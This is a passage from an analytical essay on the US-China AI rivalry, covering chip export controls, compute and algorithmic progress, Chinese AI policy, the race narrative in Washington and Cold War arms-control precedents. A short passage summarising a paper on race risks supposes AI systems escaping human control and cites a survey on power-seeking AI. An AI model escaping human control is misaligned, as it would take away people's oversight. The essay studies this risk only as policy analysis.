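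Anthropic asked for tighter limits on smuggling, foreign data centres and chip-making machines. It also wanted support for American AI exports and a law that clearly bans distillation attacks. The November rule gave it much of what it wanted on foreign data centres.

The paper leaves out a scenario in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway. Rhodium's scenario of strict controls and strong Chinese chip-making comes close. Anthropic also denies that the contest has a finish line, yet calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" after which the American lead could sustain itself. It argues that AI is starting to build better AI, so an advantage in computing power would compound. Rhodium considers this the main dispute between supporters and critics of the controls. If using AI to do AI research speeds up progress only gradually, a few years of strict controls would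 be worth much less.

### Does compute still decide the lead?

The *2028* paper states that most gains in AI have historically come from using more computing power. But seven months later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that capabilities had grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the diffusion rule's control on model weights would not have covered them.

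Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If the two countries had equal research labour, the United States would progress about 2.2 times as fast as China with six times as much compute, and about 3.1 times as fast with 12 times as much. Doubling the compute advantage, as Rhodium estimates strict controls would do, would therefore make American progress 37 per cent faster relative to China's. The real effect is probably smaller, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers and competing American developers repeat one another's experiments.

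China has also stayed closer to the United States than its shortage of chips would suggest. If the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with a sixth of its rival's computing power should be more than 15 months behind. Even Parrack's smaller ratio of 3.5 between the computing power of leading companies would mean a lag of about 11 months. The measured gap in early December 2026 was about three months between released models, and perhaps six or more if unreleased ones count.

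Methods spread more easily than chips, which may explain much of the difference. An American company may need thousands of chips to discover a better way of training, but a Chinese company can use it after reading a paper or studying the model's outputs. Compute has become more important for finding better methods, so the controls can slow Chinese discoveries. But they won't produce a long lead unless American developers keep their own discoveries secret.

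### Triolo's case against the controls

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, thinks the controls cost a great deal and achieve little. In his mid-2025 Cairo Review article, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he estimates the disruption to Nvidia, AMD, ASML, Samsung and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. The lost revenue also leaves these companies less to spend on research. He does not show how he reached this total, and Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge on the H20 chip is a small part of it.

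Triolo also argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army, and that no military supplier would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. He thinks American policymakers talk about a hypothetical decisive advantage and ignore what AI could do for Chinese medicine or clean energy. However, the Pentagon has identified Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as having ties to the Chinese military, and Anthropic reports that the army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It is hard to sell chips for hospitals while keeping the armed forces from using what those chips produce. Triolo could accept this and still say that the controls do too much harm to civilians to be justified.

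He argues that the controls achieve little, citing DeepSeek's success and Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China. He expected the pressure on Chinese companies to ease as domestic supply grew. The Cipher Brief takes the middle position that the controls bought time but encouraged a Chinese industry independent of the West. So far the shortage has not eased much. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies still call a lack of chips a main constraint, and one told an interviewer that access to American chips would make a "really huge" difference, according to Anthropic.

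Triolo's most serious warning is about war. He fears that China might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, if it believed that American companies were about to reach AGI. The FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites raises the same possibility. Triolo also thinks uncertainty about who is ahead could lead either government to consider attacking the other's data centres. More effective controls would increase this danger, so the controls cannot be both useless and the cause of it, unless Beijing reacts, as it might, to effects it expects but has not yet felt.

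### How China has responded

Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* says that China's effort to make its own chips began in 2014, and argues that the controls have since forced Chinese companies to adopt inferior products. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, reportedly gets about a third as many working chips as TSMC from a comparable process, at 40 to 50 per cent higher cost. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and China also struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Bessent thought China was probably "many years behind".

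The controls may still have changed what Chinese companies buy. A company that can get the best foreign chips has little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, and Huawei learns less without demanding customers. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, accepting slower AI progress in the short run to give Chinese chipmakers a market. Rhodium estimates that whether this effort succeeds will make a large difference by 2030.

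Beijing has also used its hold over raw materials. By May 2025 it had restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and Triolo expected production stoppages at electric-car makers. That autumn it announced much wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year in a truce with Washington. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

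On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases would go through a simpler procedure. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

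The draft would give Beijing a control of its own, the power to refuse permission for new open-weight models. If it did refuse, foreign companies would lose a cheap alternative to American products, and foreign analysts would find it harder to judge China's progress. The draft would also give the Chinese government a closer view of what its companies have built, which it would need to keep any promise about them.

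### An obstacle to agreement or something to trade

Triolo thinks American policy has blocked any international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China. Blacklisted Chinese organisations, for example, have trouble taking part in international AI conferences. Trump also saw a conflict between controls and diplomacy when he suggested in November 2026 that Lutnick might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

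The rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, the two leaders still agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. New controls therefore did not prevent a narrow agreement, but the agreement required neither country to slow down, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its AI while Washington restricted chip exports.

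Triolo would relax the controls on chips for running models to build trust. But it is hard to bargain with chips that China does not much want, as the H200 shows. Washington angered its own security experts by allowing the sales, and few orders followed. Access to the newest chips, rented computing or chip-making machines would be a more valuable offer, but also a more dangerous one, because China would keep any capability it gained even if the agreement later collapsed.

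Washington's record on chip exports makes its offers less valuable to China. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Shipments of Nvidia's H200 ended less than a year after Trump announced the sales. A Chinese company that relied on American chips would take a large risk, and Beijing has good reason to doubt any promise of future supply. Some senators want Congress to review export licences for advanced chips. That would make it harder for a president to offer licences, but a concession that Congress had accepted might last longer.

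Using the controls as a bargaining chip also conflicts with using them to slow China. Rhodium points out that if fully automated AI research is as dangerous as Amodei believes, the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Export controls are meant to ensure that China does so, with or without its consent. If Washington traded them for lower tariffs or more rare earths, it would lose that assurance. It could safely give them up only in exchange for limits on Chinese AI that it could verify.

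Rhodium expects Washington to muddle along without committing to either strict controls or a deal, because it fears retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting. If Beijing continues to build its own chip industry in the meantime, it would concede less to have the controls lifted later. Even under strict controls, strong Chinese chip-making would cut the American advantage from 12-fold in 2027 to 5-fold in 2030.

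## China's AI plans and the American belief in a race

The American case for export controls and a long lead assumes that China is pursuing the most powerful AI as hard as it can. If China has other aims, the United States may be racing against a country that isn't competing, and may be pushing it to start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues both points. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), objects that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win".

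### What Beijing has planned

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan alarmed Washington, but its targets were modest. It aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan in 2030, which Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* converts to about $190 billion in today's money. The same article cites a forecast of $224 billion for the American AI market that year, so China could meet its target and still trail the United States. The plan also called for AI laws and ethical rules. China then spent about $300 million on an AI "megaproject" that paid for dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 essay that stages a debate over China's intentions.

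In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Communist Party's Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI that does many tasks instead of one. A commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily soon explained it as AI for many tasks and added that the field was at an early stage. The industry ministry then grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse, and offered money for AGI projects that planned data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

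The main national programme since then is AI+, which is meant to spread AI through the economy much as an earlier programme, Internet+, spread the internet. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI+ does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but its promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" commits the government to very little. China's economic planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which brought the largest gains to countries that used them widely.

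China's leaders have sent mixed signals. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science policy, said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". But Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". In July 2026 Xi warned of "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, notes that Xi was not previously known to have mentioned this danger specifically for AI. She doubts he used the phrase as Western safety researchers do, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and independence from foreign technology.

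Chinese regulation has already slowed some products. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would have little reason to delay its own companies like this. However, requiring a licence for a public chatbot does not stop a company from developing a stronger model in private.

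### Money and chips

Chinese organisations have announced large sums for AI, but American ones spend several times as much. The table uses figures from ChinaTalk, Transformer and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

| Chinese spending | Per year | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China's support for AI, $140 billion over five years | $28 billion | Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture: $100 billion a year planned |
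| Alibaba's AI investment, $53 billion over three years | $18 billion | Microsoft: about $80 billion in 2025 |
| Zhipu's fundraising, about $2 billion in total | – | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI: $13 billion |

According to Brookings's tally of their announcements, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. That average is nine times Alibaba's annual figure. The Bank of China's money also has to cover robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, and state banks tend to avoid risky investments.

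Low spending is weak evidence of what China wants, because American export controls limit what its companies can buy. China's use of its chips is better evidence. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. But the chips' owners spread them over many small data centres and left many underused. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

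### What Chinese companies want

The best evidence that someone in China is racing comes from the companies. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's output, so a system that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry in the world. By October 2025 Alibaba was also talking about superintelligence, according to an NBC News report summarized in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025).

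Other Chinese technologists disagree. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, thinks today's AI is far from AGI and nobody knows how to get there. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, believes such AI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so more chips alone would not be enough. A guest writer for ChinaTalk describes a "faith gap" in Chinese technology companies, where people constantly talk about AGI without believing in it.

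Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Although this definition sounds more practical than American talk of superintelligence, a system that met it could do AI research and so help build its own successor, whatever its makers had intended.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in The Wire China in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Their evidence was mainly about the government, whose advisers mostly doubted that AGI was near. They think the real race to AGI is between American companies. ChinaTalk also found the case that China is not racing to AGI stronger, especially for government policy, but warned against treating China as a single actor. The distinction between the state and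 the companies has since become less clear. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society reports that its valuation depends partly on an expectation of government support.

Some people in Washington also think the rivalry matters more to China than to the United States. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman, who thinks Washington uses the race partly as an excuse, called it a political and economic imperative in China. A country can feel that pressure strongly without aiming for AGI, for example if it fears depending on foreign chips.

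### Moonshot's weaker hacking model

In October 2026 Moonshot deliberately made its newest model worse at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the model's weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain and still released a model far better at hacking than the last one.

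AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fear that autonomous AI will make cyberattacks much more common. That danger is hard to manage with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take it back or see how people use it. Someone who downloads the model can also train it further, which may restore some of the lost ability. Andreas Maier, who writes an AI newsletter, thought Moonshot's account of the change was unusually frank for a product launch. He added that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

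Moonshot was close to the best American developers that month, so its decision is evidence that a company in a tight race can still be somewhat cautious. But Moonshot gave up little, because few customers pay for a model that writes attacks, and it still claimed to rival the best American models at programming. It may also have expected Beijing to demand such a step soon. A delay of several months to make a model safer would be a much stronger sign of restraint.

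### How the story took hold in Washington

American fear of losing an AI race began with the reaction to China's 2017 plan, according to Transformer. The New Yorker reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

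In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about how his company had treated its users, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of them. He warned that if the United States restricted innovations such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The warning gave senators a reason to treat Facebook leniently.

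Companies that sell to the armed forces used the same argument to call for bigger budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. In January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

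Many people who spread the story of a race had no product to sell. Under President Biden, officials and researchers who feared AGI came to believe that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They wanted to keep it from China, mainly through export controls on chips. Some of the think tanks that influenced them received money from a foundation concerned with global catastrophes.

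Trump's advisers still described AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, winning meant the world would run on American technology. In July 2025 the administration published *Winning the Race*, an action plan whose first line describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulations, quicker approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI. It also discouraged states from regulating AI.

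American officials have therefore cited the race in support of opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials cited it as a reason to keep American chips out of China, and Sacks cited it as a reason to let China buy some of them. This fits Edelman's view that the race serves largely as a justification, but it could also mean that people who sincerely believe in a race disagree about how to win it.

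### The race as an argument against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on its AI action plan, using the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

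Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would hold back its own. R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason for the revocation, since it came out the same day.

The argument that regulation would make the United States lose to China does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that it never became law. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that it thought would help China. Another Transformer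 article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), concluded that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that month's elections, while groups that wanted more safety did well.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims about China, but it does not make them false. Nvidia also has an interest, since it wants Washington to worry less about selling chips to China. Many critics of the arms-race story are not independent of one another. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the Wire China essay, and Rendall and colleagues quote him in support of the same conclusion.

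### Five contests instead of one

Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, accepts that the United States and China are competing but thinks that Washington has fixed on only one part of the contest. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide it into five races:

| Race | How the two countries stand |
|---|---|
| To invent the most capable AI | The United States has a narrow and fragile lead |
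| To use AI in defence and intelligence | China can turn civilian technology into military tools more easily |
| To use AI throughout the economy | The United States is strong in software, China in factories and robots |
| To supply the world with AI systems | American companies favour rich countries, and China courts poorer ones |
| To the bottom on safety | Both are tempted to cut corners, and both should avoid it |

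China emphasizes using AI because of its economic circumstances. It installs more industrial robots than any other country, has some factories that run without workers, and needs machines to make up for an ageing population. It also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so relying entirely on ever larger models would suit it badly. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game", although they are also rushing to build world-class models.

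In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kahl says Washington agrees on the need to compete with China but not on what the competition should achieve. He rejects the hope that pressure will make the Chinese government collapse. If China is here to stay, the aim can only be to remain secure and prosperous beside it, and that aim has no finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly compares the spread of AI through an economy to a marathon.

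Different goals make it easier for both countries to be careful, except in the military contest. There, a general who fears the other side's AI may deploy a system before anyone has tested it properly. Kahl and Mitre therefore want the United States to compete hard in the first four races while working with China on a few safety problems, starting by sharing information about accidents.

### Can belief in a race create one?

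In *Against racing to AGI*, a paper from July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing into four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who that is.
4. Some other country is racing already or probably will.

A government has little influence over whether the first three are true, but it can make the fourth come true by how it behaves. A country that races refuses to slow down and tries to slow its rival. The rival sees both and concludes it is in a race. If the rival then speeds up, the first government has the evidence of a race that it lacked at the start.

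The stag hunt table from the first section shows that a small loss of confidence may be enough to make China race. Suppose Beijing is 80 per cent sure that Washington will be careful. China then expects 5.0 points from being careful and 4.6 from racing, so it is careful. If American talk of dominance lowers Beijing's confidence to 60 per cent, China expects 4.0 from being careful and 4.2 from racing, so it races, even though the payoffs in the table are the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race at any level of confidence, and American talk would make no difference. The claim that belief creates the race therefore depends on both governments fearing disaster enough to prefer mutual caution.

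*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an August 2025 article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, applies a similar idea to regulation, arguing that when both governments drop safety rules, both end up less safe. Abiri argues that deregulation brings none of the benefits claimed for it, which are a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. To show that leads don't last, he cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentages are a poor measure of a lead, but a gap of a few months supports the same point. On innovation, he argues that clear rules attract investment and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. That comparison is less convincing, since the standards created demand for cleaner cars, whereas a safety test for AI may only add a step before release.

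Rendall and colleagues' *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, sets out what the United States could lose by provoking China. It names three risks:

- **Losing the race.** At most one country can win, and it might be China.
- **War.** A race would hasten the use of AI in military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and make it harder to judge which side is stronger. A country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack first.
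- **Loss of control.** AI systems could escape human control altogether, which would be a disaster for the winner too.

The authors think a preventive war is unlikely while most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, but would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. On the risk of losing control of AI, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more.

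They doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun, partly because neither country has imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. That evidence is weakening. In autumn 2026, China proposed controls on its AI exports, and the United States restricted the rental of computing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Reuters report that China had told its leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States.

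There is some direct evidence that American talk of a race affects Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. But a year later Xi gave AI safety more attention than before. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at Eurasia Group, connects this with China's progress. In Lu's account, Beijing saw the dangers of Chinese models as distant when they were far behind, and now it wants to be taken seriously as a world leader. So American talk of a race may have weakened some Chinese advocates of safety without deciding Chinese policy.

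### Capability, changing intentions and secrecy

Those who still think the United States must race can reply, with good reason, that China's abilities matter more than its plans. Chinese models are only about three months behind, so a six-month American pause could put China ahead even if Beijing had never wanted to win a race. Evidence about Chinese intentions therefore does little to show that the United States could safely stop alone. It is more helpful for judging whether Beijing would join a slowdown, because a government that mainly wants to use AI in factories and hospitals gives up less by agreeing to limits on the most powerful systems.

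Intentions can also change quickly. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor, called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, but by February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. ChinaTalk warned that its conclusion described only early 2025. It said the signs of a change would be a new tone in public statements and a rapid pooling of money and chips. China's government could change its mind in a week, but building large data centres would take much longer, especially while export controls limit its supply of chips, so other countries would probably have some warning.

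A secret programme might give less warning, since it would not appear in any public plan. A very large training run of 10^26 operations would take about 100,000 H200 chips one month, or about 8,000 chips one year, at 40 per cent of their peak speed. In a country with more than a million AI chips, 8,000 would be fairly easy to hide. An all-out race would be harder to hide because it would also need chips for thousands of experiments, as well as electricity, buildings and many of the country's best researchers.

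*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that American intelligence agencies look for such signs by tracking smuggled chips, important researchers and the power used by Chinese data centres. The paper also warns against overestimating Chinese AI progress, as Western observers have done in the past, because a government that wrongly believes it is in a close race may take risks it would otherwise refuse. Beijing also has trouble judging American progress, because American companies have kept some of their strongest models from the public.

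## How the Cold War rivals limited dangerous weapons

Although the United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades preparing for nuclear war with each other, between 1963 and 1972 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, limit their long-range missiles and give up biological weapons. Both largely kept the nuclear agreements, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the one on biological weapons. Before these agreements, the United States had believed for several years that it was behind in the arms race when it was ahead.

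### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies estimated in November that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 in 1961. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

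There was no solid evidence for the figure of 500 Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers of Soviet bombers in photographs and found that the factory made them in batches of five instead of ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, but the analysts still believed the Soviet Union wanted to destroy those targets, so they replaced the bombers with missiles and kept the same number.

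The table shows how estimates of the Soviet force in 1961 fell.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | Joint estimate | 500 by the end of the year, in a crash programme |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| February 1960 | CIA | 140 |
| February 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | Main estimate | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 |
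| September 1961 | Main estimate | 10 to 25 |

The true number was four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Even the Army and Navy estimates, which few people in Washington took seriously, had been far too high.

Each service's estimate suited its budget. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, while the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. An executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, and Symington took the claim to President Eisenhower. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that he boasted his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in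 Soviet power. American officials also made an uneven comparison until January 1960, setting the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build against the number the United States planned to build.

Proving that the missiles did not exist was harder than finding them would have been. American spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and some officers argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September American intelligence agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the likely missile areas, but that was enough for the "sharp downward revision" in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate,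 NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961). The Air Force dissented, partly because it thought the Soviets must have many missiles to pursue such an aggressive foreign policy.

The scare after Sputnik led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. But it is hard to say how many American missiles were due to the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, discovered within weeks of taking office in January 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. In an interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that the United States had about 6,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. He still bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The head of the bomber and missile force had wanted 10,000 and the Air Force chief 3,000, while a White House adviser thought that about 400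 would be enough.

McNamara knew by then that there was no missile gap. But new missiles took five to seven years to reach their silos, and he could not know what the Soviet Union would build in the meantime, so he planned for something close to the worst case. He also saw that American superiority was dangerous. A Soviet leader facing 20 warheads for every one of his own would be "scared to death", and might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing everything.

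The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than it had overestimated them (Wohlstetter 1974). His own warnings about vulnerable American bombers had added to the alarm of the late 1950s, and he disagreed with the common conclusion from the missile gap that governments exaggerate their rivals' strength. He also noted that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen steeply from its 1956–61 level, which does not fit the picture of a race that keeps accelerating.

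The declassified record supports him on the estimates. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), published by the Office of the Historian, analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers. Another estimate published by the Office gives 205 to 235 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1964. A few years later, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 by fiscal year 1968, well above the 514 to 582 the agencies had forecast.

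### The Cuban crisis and the test ban

Khrushchev had few missiles that could reach the United States, but he had several hundred that could reach Europe. Many historians think he sent some of these to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the shortage. The United States discovered them in October, and for 13 days the two countries were closer to nuclear war than ever before or since. Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

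In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis made both leaders want an agreement, and talks on a test ban had already begun in 1958. Both countries had stopped testing for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Radioactive fallout had also made atmospheric tests unpopular around the world. The main obstacle was inspection. A small underground test can look like an earthquake from a distance, so the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered no more than three.

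The treaty avoided the problem by not banning underground tests. Each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory. But both countries kept developing new warheads through underground tests, so the treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race.

### Satellites, parity and the treaties of 1972

By 1967 both countries had more than enough weapons to deter an attack. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* of September 1967, McNamara calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads. Adding warheads to a force that large changed little, regardless of which country had more.

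Defences against missiles threatened this balance. If one country built a shield, the other would have to build more missiles to get through it, and would worry that its rival might now dare to strike first. McNamara explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. American military chiefs wanted a shield and cited Tallinn, a mysterious new Soviet system, as a reason to build one. According to the Office of the Historian, Tallinn turned out to be weak and posed no major threat to American missiles.

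Soviet leaders became more willing to negotiate as they caught up with the United States. In a commentary from 1968, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the American broadcaster Bill Downs argued that Moscow would never have accepted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or talks on missiles, if it had not felt as strong as the United States. Parity mattered to Washington too, because it could no longer hope to keep its superiority at a reasonable cost.

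The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on strategic weapons in November 1969 and signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,600 on land for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, with separate limits for submarines.

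Satellites made the freeze possible because each government could check the other's missile sites without either having to admit inspectors. By 1972 the United States had been photographing Soviet sites from space for 12 years. The National Security Archive lists Corona, which searched wide areas from 1960, Gambit, which took sharper pictures from 1963, and Hexagon, which replaced Corona from 1971. The Soviet Union had its own satellites, and the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's.

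The agreements limited only part of the competition. Satellites could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile and wanted to keep that advantage, so the freeze did not limit the number of warheads per missile. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. Still, neither built a national missile shield, and the treaty limiting missile defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

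### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His written order, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, treated them separately from chemical weapons, which the United States kept so that it could retaliate if another country used them first. The army destroyed its biological weapons over the next few years and confined itself to defensive research.

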